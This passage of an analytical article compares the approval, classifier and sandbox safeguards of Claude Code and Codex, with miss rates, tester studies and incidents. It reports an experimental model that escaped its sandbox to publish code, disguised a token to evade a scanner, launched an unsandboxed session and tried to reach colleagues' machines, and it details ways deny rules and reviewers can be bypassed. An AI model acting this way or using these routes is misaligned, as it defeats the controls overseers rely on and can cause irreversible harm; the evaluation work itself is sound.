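The 17% figure may also be optimistic for new cases. Anthropic used the 52 overeager actions to tune the first stage and compare different inputs, so the design may fit them better than it fits others. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a classifier to detect.

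The synthetic set gives a tighter estimate, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. But Anthropic generated these attempts itself, and all of them involve sending data out, so they provide little evidence about deletions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. It relied on what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as the user writing "clean up the PR" or having approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks elsewhere.

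This is a problem with approvals as much as with classifiers. In auto mode, the user has usually written their messages before anyone knows which calls the task will need, whereas the finance manager approved one specific refund. The classifier therefore has to infer what the user would have said about each call. A company that needs certainty about an approval should use an ask rule, which makes Claude Code show the user the actual command.

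Anthropic argues that 17% is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action. That seems fair, but it doesn't show how many people review carefully. Anthropic later tested this by comparing the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

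The March figures also describe an older version. In March, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the default in November was Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's server now does the review instead. The classifier also blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch in March, but by November it allowed them by default.

### No verdict, repeated blocks and runs without a user

Claude Code fails closed when the classifier check fails or isn't available. It blocks an action if it can't read the classifier's answer, if the server's check times out, or if a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request. After ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server, it can stop the turn. If auto mode isn't available when a session starts, the session starts in Manual mode.

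If a hook changes a call after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can refuse the changed call, which is the right way to treat edited arguments. If the user switches modes while a check is running, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have required the check.

The review of a subagent's finished work is looser. If the classifier objects to the work, or can't review it, the main agent still receives the report with a warning attached. The risk is limited because each of the subagent's actions has already gone through the normal checks, but the main agent may still rely on a report that the classifier has flagged.

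When the classifier blocks a call, Claude gets an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because Claude tries something else and carries on. But an overeager agent also gets another attempt. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous calls and each miss were independent, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt will tend to block similar ones, and most second attempts are safer than the first. A limit on attempts is still clearly worth having.

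If the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. Neither limit can be changed in the settings.

In March, Anthropic wrote that if Claude Code reached the limit with no user present to prompt, it would end the run. According to the November documentation, the action is still blocked, but Claude keeps working. The newer rule avoids losing a night's work over a few mistaken blocks, but it also removes the limit on attempts in runs that nobody is watching. A company that uses auto mode for unattended jobs could restore the limit by having its own program count the blocks and stop the run.

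Unattended runs start in auto mode only if someone chooses it. In recent versions they otherwise start in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any call that would need approval unless a rule, a hook or the developer's own approval function permits it.

### Broad allow rules and forgotten boundaries

People who tire of permission prompts write rules to avoid them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

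Claude Code suspends these rules when the user enters auto mode and restores them afterwards, because otherwise the calls that most need review would bypass the classifier. It also suspends rules that let Claude run package-manager scripts or start subagents freely. Anthropic admits that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete.

Narrow rules, such as one that permits a project's test command, stay in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a destructive argument that its author didn't anticipate. One setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands, so that the classifier reviews all of those commands. This slows routine commands, but the delay is probably worth it for an agent with access to anything irreplaceable.

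Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions, even ones it would normally allow. The limit holds until the user lifts it, even if Claude concludes that the condition has been met. Lemkin's freeze at Replit had no separate classifier to enforce it.

However, Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules. The classifier takes them from the conversation at each check. In a long session, Claude Code shortens the conversation to fit the model's context, and the message that set the limit may be lost. If it is, the classifier has no basis for blocking the push, and the user isn't notified. The risk is greatest in the longest sessions, which people are least likely to be watching.

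Putting the limit in the project's standing instructions helps, because both Claude and the classifier receive those separately from the conversation. But the classifier still has to interpret them, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. Claude Code applies deny rules without using a model.

Even a deny rule can be bypassed. For shell commands, it matches the text of the command as Claude usually writes it. The same program can often be started with a different command, and Anthropic states that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". File rules cover Claude's file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the files directly. Only a sandbox, or permissions on the resource, can block every way of reaching it.

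Installed extensions, which Anthropic calls mods, are another exception. On a machine with neither centrally managed settings nor a company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. If the machine has either one, the deny rule takes precedence by default. An individual developer who relies on deny rules should therefore be as careful about installing mods as about the rules.

Companies can also add rules to the classifier. A developer's personal exception can override a company's soft block, so anything the company wants to forbid outright belongs in a managed deny rule. A custom list of blocks replaces the built-in list unless it contains the marker that includes the defaults. A company that adds a single hard block without that marker would lose the built-in protection against sending data outside. Claude Code has a command that displays the rules in force, and it makes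 sense to run it after every change.

Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored in a project's own folder, so a downloaded repository can't loosen the classifier with its own exceptions.

### The report of 48,000 deleted files

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 Reddit post in which a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test environment, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

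The only source for this account is a post that its author later deleted. Neither this article nor TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published two days earlier, reports which permission mode or rules were in force. Auto mode had been the default on individual plans for about six weeks, but the developer may have chosen another mode or used another kind of account. The case therefore doesn't show that either the classifier or manual approval failed.

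If the account is accurate, the danger would have been hard for either a user or the classifier to catch. The agent had permission to rebuild the test environment, and a command to clear it would have looked like part of that job. The command was dangerous because of where the junctions led. A user approving it might not have remembered them, and a classifier that doesn't receive tool results would have missed them even if Claude had listed the folders just before. When Claude uses its built-in file tools, Claude Code resolves junctions and checks both the path and its real location, but it doesn't do this for files that a running script deletes.

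Recovery also failed because the deletion destroyed the file contents stored in the local Git repository, leaving only a list of file names. Claude Code's undo feature wouldn't have helped much because, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, it tracks changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not files deleted through shell commands. A copy of the repository on another machine, which the agent had no permission to delete, would have saved whatever the developer had committed and pushed there.

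## Codex: approval at the edge of a sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets most of its protection from a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which can block a file deletion however a script attempts it. Codex runs commands freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval only to do something the sandbox forbids, whereas Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands wherever they act. Codex's approach makes reviews rare, but an action that does all its damage inside the sandbox gets no review.

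### Two separate controls

OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, describes two controls. The sandbox limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask before going beyond those limits. Users can answer these requests themselves or have a separate agent answer them through a feature called Auto-review.

The limits apply to every program that a command starts. In the usual mode for local work, `workspace-write`, commands can change files in the project folder and temporary folders but can't use the network.

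Suppose Codex is tidying a project and proposes a command to delete a folder of old data exports. The outcome depends on both settings, and on whether the folder is inside the project or beside it:

| Sandbox | Approval policy | Folder inside the project | Folder beside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex asks | Codex asks |
| `read-only` | `never` | The sandbox blocks it | The sandbox blocks it |
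| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | Codex asks | Codex asks |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Runs without review | Codex asks |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | Runs without review | The sandbox blocks it |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Runs without review | Runs without review |

Under the `never` policy, Codex doesn't ask for approval. With a sandbox in place, this is stricter than `on-request`, because nobody can approve a command to run outside the sandbox. That suits unattended overnight jobs. The dangerous setting is `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox.

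According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` when the project is under version control, and `read-only` when it isn't. But Git can't restore files that were never committed, and people often don't commit data exports, so the deletion in the fourth row could be permanent.

Codex protects the Git history by making Git's own folder read-only inside the sandbox. A command run there can delete the working copy of a file but not the committed versions. In the reported loss of 48,000 files, the deletion destroyed both the working copies and the committed versions.

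Users can also write rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI (2026) describes two that it uses internally, which let Codex run read-only commands to view proposed code changes and inspect running services. OpenAI also uses settings that users can't override to prevent its staff from turning the sandbox off.

Broader rules can defeat both the sandbox and the approval requirement. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with neither sandbox nor approvals.

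### Harm that never reaches the edge

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that an agent can still do harm within the default limits. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a code-formatting tool installed in the project folder. The user's editor may run the altered tool outside the sandbox the next time it saves a file. Git often ignores the folder where such tools are installed, so the user might not notice the change when reviewing the agent's work.

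The default limits also let commands read most files on the machine, because compilers and other tools need files outside the project. Codex's defaults would therefore have allowed the search in which the PocketOS agent found an API token in an unrelated file. The deletion request to Railway needed the network, so Codex would have had to ask for approval before sending it.

If Crane had turned on network access without restricting destinations, the deletion would have counted as an action inside the sandbox. The sandbox controls what a command can reach from the user's machine but has no information about what a remote server does with a request. Codex can limit traffic to a list of approved domains, but a list that includes the hosting company permits requests to delete a volume as well as to check its size.

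Codex also lets users make chosen files unreadable, which OpenAI suggests for secrets stored on the machine. That would have kept the token from the agent if someone had known it was there.

### A second agent answers the request

OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April 2026 because people were evading Codex's approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch to full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand.

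Auto-review changes only who answers approval requests. It handles requests to run a command outside the sandbox, use a blocked network connection, edit files elsewhere on the machine or open a new website in the browser, as well as calls to outside tools that need approval. Requests to operate another application on the user's computer still go to the user.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps, but rarely does.

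Codex's reviewer therefore has more information than Claude Code's classifier. If the main agent has just listed the exports folder, the reviewer may be able to tell what the deletion would remove. But the reviewer is also more exposed to planted instructions and to the main agent's justifications for its actions.

The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorization from the user and must not match a deny rule. The policy prohibits critical-risk actions. If the user wrote "delete the old exports next to the project", the reviewer has good grounds to approve deleting the exports folder. "Free up some space" is much weaker authorization for an irreversible deletion.

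When the reviewer refuses, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

Codex ends the turn after 3 refusals in a row, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. The second limit is needed because any other outcome resets the count of consecutive refusals. An agent that gets one harmless request approved after every two refusals would never reach three in a row, but its fourteenth request would be the tenth refused. Ordinary work should rarely trigger either limit, since the reviewer refuses only about 1 request in 100. Stopping the turn seems safer than Claude Code's current practice of letting unattended runs continue after repeated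 blocks.

Codex blocks the action if it can't build the request, run the review or read the answer. It also blocks the action after a timeout, but tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might mistake the timeout for a refusal and abandon a good plan.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can pick the action from a list of recent ones and approve it for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This approval is much narrower than approving a tool for the rest of a session, which Codex also permits when the user answers the prompts.

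In April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog, reports that a code change that month replaced the fixed name "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review". If so, OpenAI can put a different model behind that name, and the April test results may not describe the current reviewer. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, gives the mode's later name as "approve for me" and doesn't identify the model. As of September, desktop app users still had to enable the mode in the settings before they could select it.

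### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex continues in a safer way. After the other 3, it stops and asks the user.

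Codex therefore interrupts the user 3 times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction that fits OpenAI's overall estimate of roughly 200-fold. Much of the convenience comes from the sandbox, since without it all 10,000 actions would need some other check. OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the task and on how the user configures the sandbox.

It's tempting to count the 7 refusals as 7 disasters averted, but the published figures don't support that. OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that users had themselves approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9%, applied to 720 harmless requests, gives six or seven refusals. Every refusal in the snapshot could therefore have been a mistaken one. (Some users approve without reading, so some of those refusals may have been right after all.)

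The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 unreviewed ones were dangerous. OpenAI therefore had to use other tests to find out how many dangerous requests the reviewer catches.

### Results on dangerous actions

Dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's internal traffic to give a useful sample, so Trębacz and colleagues combined existing tests with synthetic ones. They report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer refuses. The miss rate is the remainder:

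| Test | What it covers | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | Unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three attack types | Running untrusted code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, all attack types | Also destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard) | Whole runs, with a catch if the reviewer would refuse any action in the run | 96.1% | 3.9% |

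The 99.3% recall figure is the least useful one in the table for irreversible actions because it leaves out deletions. In a footnote, OpenAI reports 90.2% recall when deletions and tampering are included, so recall on those two types must be well below 90%. If the set contained only these five types, with equal numbers of cases, average recall on deletions and tampering would be about 77%.

OpenAI says that in most of the missed cases, the reviewer allowed the action because it wasn't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That's plausible, because deleting a folder of temporary build files, for example, does little harm. But OpenAI doesn't say how often the researchers agreed, and they may have known the reviewer's verdict when they judged the cases. Also, in a prompt-injection test, the instruction to delete comes from planted text, so the user never asked for even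 a minor deletion. OpenAI intends Auto-review to block instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's. It would help to have people rate the severity of the missed cases without knowing the verdicts.

The overeager cases are closer to what happened at PocketOS, where nobody planted anything. Codex's reviewer missed roughly one in ten of them. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, but Anthropic used 52 real cases and OpenAI used synthetic ones, so we can infer little from the difference about which reviewer is better. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of cases, so we can't judge how precise its percentages are.

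The MonitoringBench figure needs to be interpreted separately because it counts a run as caught if the reviewer refuses any action in it, even after the damage is done. A run with many actions therefore gives the reviewer many chances to make a catch.

### Labels on outside tools

Some tool calls don't go through the sandbox. If a hosting company offers a `delete_volume` tool through an MCP server, calling it deletes the volume on the company's machines, and no command on the user's machine needs extra permission. For such tools, Codex relies on the approval mode the user has configured and on MCP annotations, which are labels that the tool's author supplies.

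The two relevant annotations are the read-only hint, which declares that a tool changes nothing, and the destructive hint, which declares that a tool's changes may delete or overwrite things instead of only adding to them. Under the 2025 versions of the MCP specification, an application should assume that an unlabelled tool can make changes, including destructive ones.

A label is the author's claim about the tool, and the protocol doesn't enforce it. The author may lie, or may label a tool read-only and later add a feature that deletes old records. Even an honest label covers the whole tool, so a general database tool gets the same label whether a call counts the records or erases them. The author also can't know whether the user's account keeps deleted volumes for a week.

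For these reasons, the 2025 specification told applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. It also said that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and recommended that applications ask users to confirm operations. In technical standards, "should" is weaker than "must", so an application that runs some tools without asking can still conform.

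Codex always requires approval for calls to a tool whose own labels include "destructive", even if they also include "read-only". This is the safer choice because a false "destructive" label leads to an unnecessary review, while a false "read-only" label could let a deletion through.

The rule covers only tools that are labeled destructive. For a tool that can delete anything important, users should require approval themselves and not depend on its author's label. If they have turned on Auto-review, the reviewing agent can give the approval. A company that needs a person's consent for `delete_volume` would have to keep the user as the reviewer, or enforce the approval at the hosting company.

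### From single actions to sequences

OpenAI reports that in tests by people and by automated attackers, Auto-review sometimes approved commands it should have left to the user. Trębacz and colleagues are working on those cases but don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. They also don't offer it as a defence against a model that hides its intent, which could make a request that looks innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. They recommend separate monitoring for that, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

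Less than three months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that had got past its controls without hiding anything. The model was trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Although the sandbox was supposed to block outside access, the model found a vulnerability after about an hour and published its method.

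OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, nobody could exactly undo the publication once outsiders had seen it and acted on it. Only the sandbox had been preventing the publication, so when it failed, nobody received an approval request that they could have refused.

Checking actions one at a time wasn't enough in a second case, where steps that could each look acceptable added up to evading a refusal. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored the task. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and said in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

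Auto-review has some protection against this, because its transcript includes earlier messages and tool calls. But it runs only when the main agent asks to cross a boundary. If the model finds a way through the boundary, or splits its work into steps that never need permission, no request reaches the reviewer.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models forgot them during long runs.

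The monitor can detect a pattern that no single action reveals, but it may do so too late. In the disguised-token case, a pause after the second attempt could still prevent a third. If the last step of a sequence deletes a database, the pause has to come before that step. OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor evaluates each action before it runs, so a company whose agents can take irreversible actions would still want a check on each of those actions.

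OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model doesn't necessarily repeat the behaviour in a replay.

Its examples of low-severity misses are a little worrying. In one, the model started a second Codex session, with the sandbox and approvals turned off, to use a tool that didn't require either change. In another, it tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In a third, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system, which did no harm because the command timed out before it ran.

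## Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers: human approval against automatic review

Codex's reviewer missed about one in ten overeager actions in testing, and Claude Code's classifier missed about one in six. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on what users would have done with the same requests. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared human testers directly with the classifier. The testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. This is good evidence that people who click through routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence about a careful reviewer who gets a few serious requests.

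### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment prepared for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The classifier then judged the same commands.

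The testers stopped 143 commands and the classifier stopped 937. The classifier stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used the classifier and also had people like these testers approve every call it let through, missed commands would fall from 116 to 110 (11.0% to 10.4%). That is a very small gain for interrupting someone at every step.

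The gain is small partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier stopped, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others. A second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. This is a reason to put a sandbox or a retention period behind the classifier before adding another reviewer of the same text.

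The table also suggests that letting people overrule the classifier is risky. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it stopped, about 85%, so most of the protection could disappear if Claude Code turned each block into an ordinary-looking prompt. A prompt that explained the classifier's objection might work much better, but the experiment didn't test one.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after answering many harmless ones. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly may get that far more often than people who read. Fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation for the low overall rate, because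 testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

### How far the result carries

The testers didn't own the code and had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk has a much better reason to read the prompt. The testers were also mainly trying to finish a coding task, and the one dangerous request came among many routine ones.

The experiment doesn't include a false-block rate for the testers either, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100% on the published measure. Knowing that rate probably wouldn't make the testers' result look better, since 13.6% is poor at any false-block rate, but a full comparison would need both numbers.

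Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells the product. *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu told the developer Simon Willison in a public interview that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, so this interest is less likely to have affected the count of 143 than the choices behind it, such as which commands qualified as clearly dangerous. If Anthropic favoured the kinds of commands its classifier already had rules for, the classifier would look better than it is. It is somewhat reassuring that the classifier's 89% is not far above the 83% it scored on real overeager actions in March.

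Two independent experiments help judge the objection about stakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of an assistant's actions, such as booking travel and tidying files. Some actions went beyond the assigned task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

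| Study and type of prompt | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, plain-language prompt for every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

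These people also had nothing at stake but stopped far more bad requests, so low stakes alone can't explain Anthropic's result. More likely explanations are that reviewing was their task, bad requests were common, the sessions were short and, in Yan's study, the prompts were in ordinary language. The bad requests also differed. Although buying a $12 travel insurance policy that nobody asked for is easier to forgive than running a dangerous shell command, it is also easier to recognise as a mistake.

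The higher rates are still not good enough for irreversible actions. One of Yan's unrequested actions was to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 of the 34 people who had to approve every action allowed it. An attentive reviewer is much better than one who approves out of habit, but a company shouldn't treat even an attentive reviewer's approval as proof that a deletion is safe.

### Reviewers overestimate their own attention

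People who use coding agents at work describe themselves as more selective than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. About a third had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they check requests more closely when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

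If the last figure describes what people do, manual approval protects against deletions better than the 13.6% suggests, because users save their attention for the requests that need it. But other studies give reason to doubt such reports. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. They reviewed finished work rather than permission requests, but a dangerous command in a permission prompt usually gives no visible sign of a fault either, because nothing has failed yet.

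The gap is larger when the agent itself is misleading. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people on realistic tasks with a compromised agent. About 75% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but only 8.6% noticed anything wrong and 2.7% correctly identified the deception. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. In Yan's study, participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission designs, including the one that let through the most unrequested actions. A company therefore can't tell from its reviewers' confidence whether they are catching anything. A better test is to insert a few harmless dummy requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers refuse.

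### Approvals and rejections in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in normal use. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic infers from this difference that people scrutinise plans but approve commands with little scrutiny.

That is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users missed. If 99 of 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users who approve 97% may be approving some dangerous commands and refusing some harmless ones, and the figure doesn't show how often they do either. The plan figure has a similar problem, because users may reject a harmless plan that isn't what they wanted. Rejecting it may mean "use the other library", and plans presumably need that sort of correction far more often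 than a single command needs refusing.

Still, other data support Anthropic's reading. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of damage that agents did to files, found the same habit among the causes. It links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. The reports show that some of the losses are real, but they can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, because people don't file a report when nothing happens.

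### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a production database would score 7.

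Serious harm (severity 7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is valuable because it concerns real work, but it is easy to misread because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that each mode had 10,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 100 manual ones and 300 auto ones. Then 6.3% would be about 6 serious cases under manual approval, and 2.4% would be about 7 in auto mode. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but a slightly higher rate of harm across all sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the flagging rates, so we can't rule this out.

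Users also chose their own modes. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and those who turned it on may have had different projects, backups or levels of experience. The difference in session length probably counts against auto mode, since sessions that run longer without interruption have more chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user saw a prompt for each harmful action in the manual sessions. Many people had written broad allow rules, so some of those actions may have run without a prompt.

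The flagged sessions therefore fit the experiment's result but can't confirm it. A much better test would assign users to a mode at random and count harmful actions across all their sessions.

### Two outside tests

Anthropic also commissioned tests of the classifier from two outside organisations. Both sets of results come from Anthropic's own account.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

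Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The rate on unseen attacks is more useful, because Anthropic could tune the classifier to the attacks in the other set. If the unseen set also started at 12%, its final rate would be nearer 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%), which is still a real improvement. But Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected harmless actions, and a classifier can reduce its miss rate by blocking more of everything. Anthropic also notes that the 7% applies to attacks built to defeat the classifier and shouldn't be taken as its miss rate on real traffic.

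The second organisation, Trajectory Labs, compared Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run 10 times. In a real setting, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded with no review |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
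| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The differences between the table's rows mostly reflect differences between the models. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack with all checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's Auto-review than for auto mode. Auto-review cut successful attacks on its model by more than two-thirds, though 42 of 720 attempts still succeeded.

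If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would mean the true rate is probably below about 0.4%. But the attempts were 10 runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario will often end the same way. If they always did, the result would rule out only rates above about 4%.

The comparison covers the versions available on 17 July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Trajectory Labs gave both products its own basic browser tool, without the protections built into either company's browser extension. The missing protections matter because the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, which may have favoured OpenAI.

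Neither outside test included human reviewers, so neither adds anything to the comparison between people and the classifier.

### Making a request worth reading

Some requests will still go to a person, because a company requires it or because the action is too serious to leave to a classifier with a miss rate of about one in ten. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users cannot inspect and have little control over. The research suggests some ways to do better than either.

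The obvious remedy is to send fewer approval requests. The survey by Wang and colleagues compares methods for doing this. The most common is an "always allow" button, which has the worst long-term effect because each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Sandboxing is safer when configured correctly, and Anthropic reports that it cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. A third method asks only about actions that a separate check rates as risky. In controlled tests, one research system that used this method stopped every targeted attack while losing 2% of its usefulness. None of the 21 production systems in the survey had fully adopted this method by April 2026, although Codex came close by asking only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary.

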